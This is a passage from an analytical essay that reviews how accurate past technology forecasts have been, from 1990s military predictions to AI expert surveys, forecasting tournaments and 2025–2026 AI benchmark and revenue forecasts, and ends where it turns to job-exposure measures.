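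Military forecasts scored highest. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in about 2020. They came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements, with at least four grading each one, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Kott and Perconti worked at the Army's own research laboratory and presented the result as support for using long-range forecasts in managing research budgets.

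MIT's magazine *Technology Review* scored lowest. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) examined the magazine's lists of ten breakthrough technologies from 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The editors had promised "a profound impact on the economy", so Funk measured success by sales. By about 2015, only four of the 40 technologies had markets above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage.

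| Evaluation | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process of fulfilment | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating by eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | Event near the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
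| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more | Event near the predicted date | 35% (37% for technology) |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for about 2020 | Complete system tested, on sale or in trial use | 76% |
| Funk | 40 "breakthrough technologies", 2001–2005 | Sales above $10 billion | 10% |

### What counts as right

Kott and Perconti counted a statement as entirely true if somebody in any technologically developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it in the field, even as an experiment. They chose this easy test because armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon in quantity, so counting purchases would have mixed technological progress with politics. That is a sensible reason, but it means the score of 0.76 measures feasibility rather than adoption.

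The graders also thought that 81% of the same 81 statements were at least half true, and that 89% pointed to a line of research that had advanced and still attracted investment. A 1970 forecast of commercial fusion power by 2000 would meet the second standard.

Funk counted a technology as a success only if its market was very large. With a threshold of $1 billion, 12 of the 40 technologies would have passed, and with $100 million, 19 would have. The scores also depend on the market names he used. He searched for "big data" in place of data mining and "smart grid" in place of power grid control, and both counted as successes. Wireless sensor networks, from the 2003 list, stayed below $1 billion, but Funk counted the Internet of Things, which depends on cheap wireless modules and sensors, as a $130 billion technology that the magazine had missed. Some scores would also be different today.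 The market for natural language processing, from the 2001 list, was between $1 billion and $5 billion when Funk looked, and large language models have since come out of that field.

The Tauri Group counts a forecast as right if the event happens within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has to come true between 1997 and 2003, while a 30-year forecast gets nine years on either side. The group's studies differ on whether longer forecasts do worse. Fye and colleagues found that success fell sharply beyond ten years, whereas Mullins found success rates of 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer. Because the window widens with the horizon, similar success rates still allow much larger errors in years for the longer forecasts.

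Small changes in a forecast's wording can also change whether it is scored as correct. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 had come true, because developers had built some, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then had not. TechCast, a long-running project, does forecast adoption directly, by naming the year when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti cite an average error of +3/−1 years for its forecasts ten years ahead. But experts apparently judged whether a technology had reached that level, and 30% adoption comes well after first use.

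### The dispute over the record

People who have looked at this evidence disagree about how good the record is. In his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past long-range forecasting exercises. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the same organisation, was more favourable in his 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*. Dan Luu, the blogger who gave up on scoring Naisbitt, was far harsher, giving Michio Kaku 3%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%.

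Kurzweil's supporters claim that 86% of his predictions were right, counting 115 out of 147 that came true and another 12 that were off by only a year or two. Luu graded the same list and got 7%, so most of the gap must come from how lenient each grader was. Luu chose the futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid picking them by their results. They were popular authors who made bold claims for a general audience, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a panel of engineers would predict. The more accurate predictors in Luu's comparison, including the early leaders of Microsoft, had deep knowledge of their field. This seems to contradict Wise, but Luu picked them from memory, so the contrast is unreliable.

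Decent evidence supports Karnofsky's view. A 45% success rate on Kahn and Wiener's list is not bad for forecasts made 33 years ahead, given that many of the innovations were radical. In *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, Shekelle and Goldman (2018) had clinicians check a panel's 2001 predictions about Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. The clinicians judged 15 of the 17 predictions close to correct or "directionally correct", though the second category is forgiving.

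Muehlhauser's doubts are about how confident the forecasts were and how difficult they were to make. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could call each of their innovations highly likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen. They also listed "less likely" possibilities separately, with odds of up to five to one in favour (83%), so they presumably put the main list above that. If they had given every item a 90% probability and 45 came true, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Even at 65%, the bottom of the range Muehlhauser allows on a milder reading, the score would be 0.29. However, Kahn and Wiener insisted that their book did not attempt to predict "any particular aspect of the future",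 which makes it less fair to hold them to any of these figures.

The difficulty of the forecasts is harder to judge, because nobody in 1967 asked a comparison group about the same 100 innovations. As a baseline, Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time under the 30% rule. Scenarios, models and trend analysis did better, at 31 to 49%, but expert opinion succeeded in only 10 of 58 cases, or 17%. Mullins mistakenly concluded that all methods beat guessing, because the test did not find that experts were significantly worse than 21%. That result is not evidence that they did better. The review for Open Philanthropy also calls these random-guess baselines unconvincing.

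Muehlhauser seems to be right that the collections cannot show how good forecasters are in absolute terms. But comparisons within a collection are more useful, because the same graders applied the same rule to every forecast.

### Fields with steady trends

Forecasters have done best on computing fairly consistently across the collections. Albright found this for the 1967 list, and Fye and colleagues found it for computers and for autonomous or robotic technologies, though their data did not show why. In Kott and Perconti's military forecasts, those about sensing, command systems and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Narrower categories ranged from 0.95 for sensing to 0.50 for weapons that hit targets in direct view. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant even under a stricter definition of a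 correct forecast (p = 0.035).

Albright's explanation, quoted by Kott and Perconti, is that computers and communication were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Funk reached a similar view from the sales figures. All four of the magazine's big successes, and the eight large technologies that Funk thinks it missed, depended on better electronic components or faster internet connections. Such trends help forecasters predict when a technology will arrive more than what it will be used for. A forecaster who knew in 2001 that memory chips would keep getting cheaper could not have worked out from that whether social networks or tablet computers would come first.

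Mullins's comparison of methods also favours quantitative trend analysis, whose forecasts were right 48% of the time, against 16% for expert opinion. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single report that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1964, while half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of population. Two NASA documents from the 1970s allow a fairer comparison. *Outlook for Space*, which used quantitative trends, had 19 correct forecasts out of 28, and *A Forecast of Space Technology*, which used qualitative trends, had 15 out of 37.

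### Early, late or never

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for a technology as to underestimate it, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. This seems to contradict the common claim that experts expect new technology too soon, but timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened. In Mullins's statistical sample of 423 forecasts, 236 had come true at some point, and the timing analysis left out the other 187. Some of these concerned quantities like economic growth, which can miss in either direction. But a forecast that gave a year for a new machine that still does not exist decades later is the most extreme case of expecting too much too soon, and the average error in years excludes it.

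Only 19 of the 1964 RAND experts' forecasts in the sample had come true, and those events happened on average six years before the predicted date. Part of this gap may be due to forecasts of things that already existed. For example, the panel predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

Scoring a list of forecasts also misses the technologies that nobody thought to put on it. Kott and Perconti did not count these, though they consider such an omission as serious as a wrong prediction. Shekelle and Goldman found three medical breakthroughs that the 2001 panel had missed and two predictions that were wrong. Funk's eight missed technologies include smartphones, with sales of $400 billion in 2015, and cloud computing, with $175 billion. Funk chose them from the business press after they had succeeded, so the number eight means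 little. Still, an editor who includes T-rays but leaves out the smartphone has overrated one technology and underrated another, and a single figure for optimism or pessimism hides this.

### Causes that nobody coded

None of these evaluations appears to have recorded systematically why forecasts failed. The Tauri Group's coders noted the method, length, field and origin of each forecast, but had no category for technologies that never worked, worked but cost too much, met resistance from regulators or found no buyers. Gill came closest, with a telephone survey on why companies had dropped expert systems, but was following up products rather than forecasts.

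Two of Kahn and Wiener's worst-rated forecasts failed for different reasons, which the five-point scale does not record. The forecast of long human hibernation was wrong about feasibility, since such hibernation is still not possible. The forecast that nuclear explosives would be used for excavation and mining was wrong about adoption. American engineers had already tested the idea in 1962 by blasting a huge crater in the Nevada desert with a nuclear charge, but it was abandoned, in large part because of radioactive fallout and public opposition.

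Writers often blame integration problems for experts' trouble with dates. New Space Economy, for instance, says that timing depends on financing, procurement, integration, policy and supply chains, and that experts may understate integration problems. This is plausible, and Gill's interviews support something similar, but the Tauri Group did not code any of those factors. Funk blames the magazine's poor record on its reliance on university researchers, who see innovation as starting from science. The evidence is that many of the chosen technologies, such as metabolomics and glycomics, sound more like research fields than products. Funk leaves it to future research to test whether forecasts based on industry's way of thinking do better.

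Mullins also looked for combinations of attributes that would predict which forecasts succeed, and found none. The test was strict, requiring a model to explain at least 80% of the variation, but the plots also looked random. The database would produce this result if success depended on variables it lacks, such as approval and the cost of reorganising work, or if success were largely a matter of luck.

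The gap between the 76% score for military feasibility and the 10% score for commercial adoption does not isolate the effect of integration costs either, because the two collections also differ in field, period, length of forecast and boldness. A better test would grade the same forecasts twice, once for whether the technology worked by the stated date and once for whether people regularly used it. The difference would show how often feasible technologies failed to spread, though graders would still need to find out why.

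There is even less evidence on how well experts have predicted first uses. One of the four best-rated items on the 1967 list predicts "multiple applications" for lasers and similar devices, and names sensing, measuring, communication, cutting, welding, power transmission, illumination and defence. It doesn't give the order in which these uses would arrive, so a safety inspector could not have used it to decide whether to start with factories or telephone companies. The most relevant result is an old finding by Wise that Americans' predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. Where people first use a technology, and whom it first harms, are closer to effects than to the technology itself, so forecasts of them have probably been less accurate than the overall scores suggest.

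## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI

AI researchers have produced a list that, unlike Kahn and Wiener's, gives an expected order of arrival. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, sent a questionnaire to scientists who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two prestigious AI conferences, and 352 answered. It covered 32 narrow tasks, including folding laundry, writing a history essay for school and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. For each task, respondents estimated either the number of years until AI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being able to do it, or the chance that it could do so within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts repeated the survey, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

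### Which tasks would come first

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 answers that gave a number of years. In Levermore's judgement, AI had publicly done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, and the experts' probabilities implied about nine. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect. To test how much the dates mattered, Levermore shifted them all earlier or later, and also shuffled them among the tasks. The last two rows of the table are baselines calculated from the 10 successes.

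| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The experts' median dates | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.27 |
| Every date 1.5 times nearer | 0.29 |
| The same dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |
| 0% for every task (no change) | 0.31 |
| 29% for every task | 0.22 |

The experts got the overall pace about right, since moving all the dates earlier or later makes the score worse. They predicted the order less well than the gap between 0.21 and 0.31 suggests, because Levermore tried only one random shuffle, and it scored worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles. A forecaster with no view of the order, who gave every task the same 29% chance, would have scored almost as well as the experts.

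The experts gave eight tasks at least an even chance of arriving in time, and four did. Of the 24 tasks they thought less likely, six did. Luck alone would produce a split at least that good about one time in five. Fifteen of the 32 tasks had the same median date, 2026, so there is hardly any ranking among almost half of the tasks.

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. Of the four tasks that experts had expected AI to manage by then but that it had not, three were video games and the fourth was folding laundry. In 2016, the experts had predicted that a robot would fold laundry as well as the best workers about four years before a program could write simple Python code. A planner who used those dates to guess where AI would first be useful would have wrongly chosen laundries over software firms.

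In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander graded the same survey more favorably with the help of other judges. Alexander compared the date each task was first done with the median forecast and found six forecasts too early and six too late. Only Angry Birds fell outside the experts' 90% range. Alexander counted the school essay as done in 2023, the year of the median forecast, but Levermore did not count it. Neither used a panel that was blind to the forecasts, and Levermore put the number of tasks achieved somewhere between 7 and 15.

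Results from the 2022 edition cast doubt on how much skill the 2016 score reflected. Grace asked a mostly new group of 738 researchers, chosen in the same way, about the same 32 tasks. By Alexander's count, AI then achieved nine of the tasks, all sooner than the median forecast. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. The correlation between the order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

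The 2022 respondents gave future dates for some things AI had already done. They expected a poker program good enough to beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2027, but Pluribus had beaten one in 2019. They expected AI to write simple Python code in 2025, but Alexander's judges thought it had managed this in 2021. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, did five more tasks that respondents had expected to be four to ten years away.

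Respondents may have read the tasks more strictly than the judges did. "Answer factual questions better than an expert" could mean most of the time or every time, and many researchers would not have said the first ChatGPT could do this. A stricter reading would explain some of the gap, but it hardly explains the poker forecast.

Alexander suspects that experts picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever the current year was. They gave easy-sounding tasks about three years, medium ones five to ten, and very hard ones about fifty. If they had been forecasting fixed dates, the dates would have changed between 2016 and 2022 only in response to news. If they had only been picking a reasonable-sounding number of years, the dates would have slipped by six years. The median slip was three years. This habit produces accurate forecasts when progress happens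 to match the assumed speed, as it roughly did from 2016 to 2022, and inaccurate ones when progress speeds up.

### Mathematics

In a 2016 survey, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of matching the best competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, by 2051, and of proving new theorems as difficult as those published in top journals by 2066. These were the two latest dates on the survey's list.

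The forecasts for both have since moved a long way. Respondents in 2022 gave 2037 for publishable theorems and 2027 for the Putnam. In 2023 the theorem forecast moved back to about 22 years away, or 2045, according to VentureBeat. Respondents that year expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, but to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward.

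The 2023 figures are also hard to reconcile. The survey's combined forecast was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, about three years before they were expected to solve one particular kind of problem. No one person could consistently hold both views, but different respondents answered the two questions, and the analysis combined their answers in ways that may not match.

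In 2026 mathematicians stopped arguing about whether AI could do such work. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, bet in March 2025 that AI would not write a paper good enough for a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026. A month later Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, complain about the conduct of AI companies but accept that their models can solve major open problems in many fields. That same month OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models.

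Publishable theorems therefore arrived about forty years before the 2016 median and almost twenty before the 2023 one. The 2016 respondents were less wrong about the timing than this suggests, because their median date for a 10% chance was 2026. They thought the outcome unlikely but possible. Their error in the order is harder to excuse, because they expected theorems to come after every other task on the list, including a bestselling novel and a robot that could win a five-kilometre race.

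The researchers in the most recent survey had the least excuse for missing it. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 of them in 2024 and published the results in 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". The median date for AI to solve a Millennium-type problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published its solution to one less than two years after the researchers answered.

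Other groups did a little better on the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of a 2025 expert panel gave at least an 81% chance of a solution by 2040, while another quarter gave no more than 30%. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and sat on that panel, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who did predict the change, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

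### Feasibility, wording and who answers

Respondents to the survey forecast what AI could do, not how it would be used. The questionnaire counts a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try, whether or not any laboratory would decide to. The questions about whole occupations include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Correct answers would therefore identify at most the uses that somebody could try.

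The choice of tasks limits what the list can show about where AI is first used. Several measure research progress and have no customers, such as learning to sort long lists of numbers or beating novices at old Atari games after twenty minutes of practice. A few match work that people pay for, including translation, telephone banking, transcription and coding. Nothing on the list resembles drafting a business letter or summarising a long document, so even a perfect forecast of all 32 tasks would have missed those uses, much as *Technology Review* missed the smartphone.

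Answers to questions about feasibility are also hard to grade. Levermore could see only what laboratories had disclosed, and a task can be feasible without anyone having done it, so Levermore's count of ten is probably low. The experts may therefore have been slightly more pessimistic than the scores imply. The essay suggests asking instead about developments that have happened, which graders can check.

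Small changes in wording can move experts' AI forecasts by more than a decade. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested this deliberately in the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked half the respondents when AI would have an even chance of beating people at every task, and the answer was 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely this was by certain years, and the implied date was 34 years away. In the 2016 survey, respondents asked for a year said AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song in ten years, while those asked how likely this was within ten years gave it only a 27.5% chance. Levermore checked ten such pairs and found that asking for probabilities gave later dates in five, the same dates in three and earlier dates in two, so the effect is less regular for single tasks than for the question about every task.

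In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. Since an occupation is made of tasks, the two dates should be close, but the gap has exceeded sixty years in all three editions Grace and colleagues compare. They say they do not know why. Respondents may have thought about reliability, responsibility and coordination when asked about occupations, and about a clean test when asked about tasks, even though they were told to ignore adoption. If so, they were making some allowance for the difficulty of integration, but nobody can distinguish that from simple confusion.

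Survey forecasts also depend on how analysts turn each respondent's three answers into a curve and then average the curves, choices that the respondents never see. Adamczewski (2024) examined those choices in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and reports a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The published analysis put the chance that machines could do every occupation by 2103 below 50%.

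Critics also worry about who replies. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and about 15% in 2023. A reader's comment under Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argues that researchers who are relaxed about AI's risks may never have opened the email. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a different concern, that such surveys attract people who are optimistic about the field. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could identify, by characteristics such as career stage or country, responded at similar rates, but this cannot rule out a difference in opinions between those who replied and those who didn't.

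This bias does not seem to have caused the large errors. If enthusiasts had dominated the replies, the dates would probably have been too early, but those for text, code and mathematics were far too late. After seeing ChatGPT, the 2023 respondents also tended to give earlier dates than the 2022 respondents had. On 32 tasks common to both years, their even-chance dates were an average of one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later.

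### Forecasts of progress in tournaments

Forecasts in tournaments are numbers with dates attached, so they are easier to grade. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on this subject, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which have known outcomes, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

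Four of the 38 concerned test results that AI later achieved. The table gives the probability that each group had put on what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
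| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little of AI, and the superforecasters were further off. But the same people expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters also predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts predicted 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million.

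The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, as would happen if they simply expected more change everywhere. Over all 38 questions, the two groups' accuracy differed by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Individual participants did far better than a sample of the educated public, but most failed to beat two baselines, a no-change forecast and trend extrapolation. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

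These results are consistent with experts underestimating what a new technology can do and overestimating how soon anyone will build it at scale. A score on the MATH benchmark measures what a technology can do, while tonnes of captured carbon dioxide measure adoption, which depends on plants, permits and buyers. But comparing four questions with two can't prove this, because hydrogen and AI differ in too many other ways.

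Results from the public forecasting site Metaculus give a weaker hint that AI is harder to predict than other subjects. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions there, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points on the AI questions and 1.25 points on all questions. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, whose staff write scenarios of rapid AI development. Of the 421 forecasters, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, and most of these had five years or less. Half thought machines would outdo people at every task by 2030. Most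 of the forecasters came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so the sample was people who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it.

The table covers the survey's benchmark, revenue and public-opinion questions. The last column shows the actual change divided by the change forecasters expected, so 100% means they got the size of the change right.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual change as a share of the forecast change |
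|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
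| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11–15% |

The forecasters were close on the benchmarks, though they tended to underestimate results on Cybench and OSWorld. They did better than the superforecasters, but the two groups are not directly comparable. The tournament forecasts were for two or three years ahead, while these were for one. OpenAI's o3 model also reached 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified while the survey was open, and the organisers updated the starting figures several weeks after release. For people who answered with the new figures, much of the year's progress on these two tests had already happened.

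Epoch AI guesses, from the few dozen explanations that forecasters wrote, that the Cybench error had two main causes. Some forecasters expected the test to be hard and did not extend the existing trend in its scores. Many also overestimated how much fear of closer scrutiny would keep laboratories from reporting high scores on a hacking test.

Revenue was the largest miss, and an outdated starting figure does not fully explain it. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI read the forecasters' written reasoning and found that many had multiplied the starting figure by two or three, which would have given at most $19.2 billion if applied to the correct figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times in one year, which almost nobody extrapolated from past growth. Epoch AI also checked whether forecasters had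 mistaken a yearly rate for total sales in the calendar year and thought this unlikely to explain much.

Forecasters, by contrast, overestimated public concern. The median forecaster was off by 1.4 percentage points, while a no-change forecast would have been off by about 0.2. People who answered above 5% had mostly expected jobs or safety scares to push AI to the top of the news. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a round number such as 1% or 2% without much thought. Forecasters had mixed results in predicting how OpenAI would rate its own models' risks. The AI Futures Project reached the same overall verdict in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, judging the forecasters about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention.

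### The expert panel and its first results

Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters, with a sample of the public for comparison. Most of its questions run to 2030 or 2040. Todd's October 2026 essay is the most complete account of the few that have come due or been overtaken by events.

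The question most closely related to adoption was about the share of American work that people do with help from generative AI. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. The share was already about 4.1% in November 2024, so the typical panellist had forecast almost no growth in a year, while actual use grew by around 40%. The error was modest in absolute terms, and Todd's own forecast range included the right answer.

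The forecasts of test scores were much worse. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% a year before that deadline and 94% by September 2026. Todd forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

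The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AI models' time horizons, as measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of a software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a given success rate. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, already above the public's forecast and close to the other two. By then the panel also expected AI to be more important by 2040 than it had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters had raised their view about twice as much as the experts.

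Todd ranks the groups by how much they underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks only slightly. Anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion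 a year.

Todd attributes the low forecasts in the essay's record to two mistakes of method. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend held. Todd also did not fully appreciate that, while a benchmark score is low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasts that add a fixed number of points each year therefore end up far too low. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts after that. Correcting them amounts to more careful trend extrapolation, the method the older collections already favoured.

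Todd's ranking should be discounted somewhat. The groups answered different questions, and the company leaders' statements are vague enough to be interpreted in different ways. Todd also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, which gives him some interest in finding that progress beat expectations. The essay does report a forecast that may prove too high, Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026. It also says that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

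### What the errors have in common

Whether forecasts of AI are too high or too low depends on the kind of question. Recent forecasts of AI test scores were mostly too low, and forecasts of company revenue fell even further short. The one resolved forecast of use at work was somewhat low. Forecasters correctly expected little effect on the wider economy, but they expected more public alarm than there was. In 2016 researchers were too optimistic about robots and video games and too cautious about text and code. Experts on hydrogen and carbon capture overrated the technology and underrated the difficulty of fitting it into real work. That pattern doesn't easily account for the low forecast of AI use at work.

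AI software may have had unusually low integration costs for individuals. Someone with an account can draft a letter the same afternoon without getting approval or rebuilding anything. In the adoption threshold model, *F* was close to zero for these users, so *n* did not have to be large. A company that wants to use the same software for claims handling faces the ordinary integration costs. This difference would allow casual use to grow quickly while output changed little, which is consistent with what forecasters got right and wrong. None of these forecasts tested this explanation, because their questions did not separate individuals from companies.

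The pattern rests on few results, and they are not independent. The tournament resolved four AI questions, all about test scores, and the AI Digest survey added seven on benchmarks, revenue and opinion. Nearly all the errors came from a single run of strong models in 2024 and 2025, since the same systems that did well on FrontierMath also brought in subscription revenue. The results are therefore closer to one observation of a technology speeding up than to eleven separate observations of bias. In a slow year, many of the same forecasters would have looked too bold.

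The choice of technology also matters, because people who write about the 2022 forecasters' errors know that AI turned out to be the fastest-moving subject on the list, which the forecasters could not have known. Organisers have asked many questions about AI because it is advancing, which creates the same selection problem that affected Rosenberg's inventions. The two climate questions are the closest thing to a control, and their results point in the opposite direction.

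Self-selection among forecasters matters less for the direction of their errors than for how much confidence their forecasts deserve. The AI Digest's readers were probably among the people most enthusiastic about near-term AI progress, yet they forecast only about half the actual revenue. A less enthusiastic group would presumably have forecast even less. But people who share an outlook will be right or wrong together, and Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level machines before 2030 did no better over the year than those who did not.

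Revenue is easy to measure but a poor guide to where people use AI. The AI Digest question covered revenue from three companies and left out Google, whose models people reach through products they already have. People who use free versions add nothing to revenue. A firm that spends heavily on one coding tool can count for as much as thousands of teachers, and revenue doesn't measure whether the buyer got anything useful. Revenue of $30 billion is good evidence that somebody values AI, but it doesn't show whether the buyers are banks, hospitals or software start-ups living on investors' money.

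None of the resolved questions in the tournament, the AI Digest survey or the panel was about which occupation or sector would use AI first. The share of work that people do with AI is a single national figure, so forecasters could have got the 4% exactly right while being wrong about which occupations used AI. Mostly economists have tried to predict which jobs AI would reach first, working from lists of the tasks in each job.

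## Which jobs AI was expected to reach first, and where it is used

Economists who try to predict which jobs a technology will reach usually start with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and abilities involved in about 900 occupations. They use it to calculate an exposure measure, a score for how much of an occupation's work the technology could in principle do or speed up. Officials and journalists have often read these scores as forecasts, though the people who create them generally say they describe only what is feasible. The two best-known measures, from 2013 and 2023, differ most on creative and professional work.

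### Seventy labelled jobs and a model

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, built the older measure in 2013 to estimate which American jobs computers and robots could take over. They worked in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data. They labelled the job 1 if it could and 0 if it couldn't, and chose only jobs about which they felt confident.
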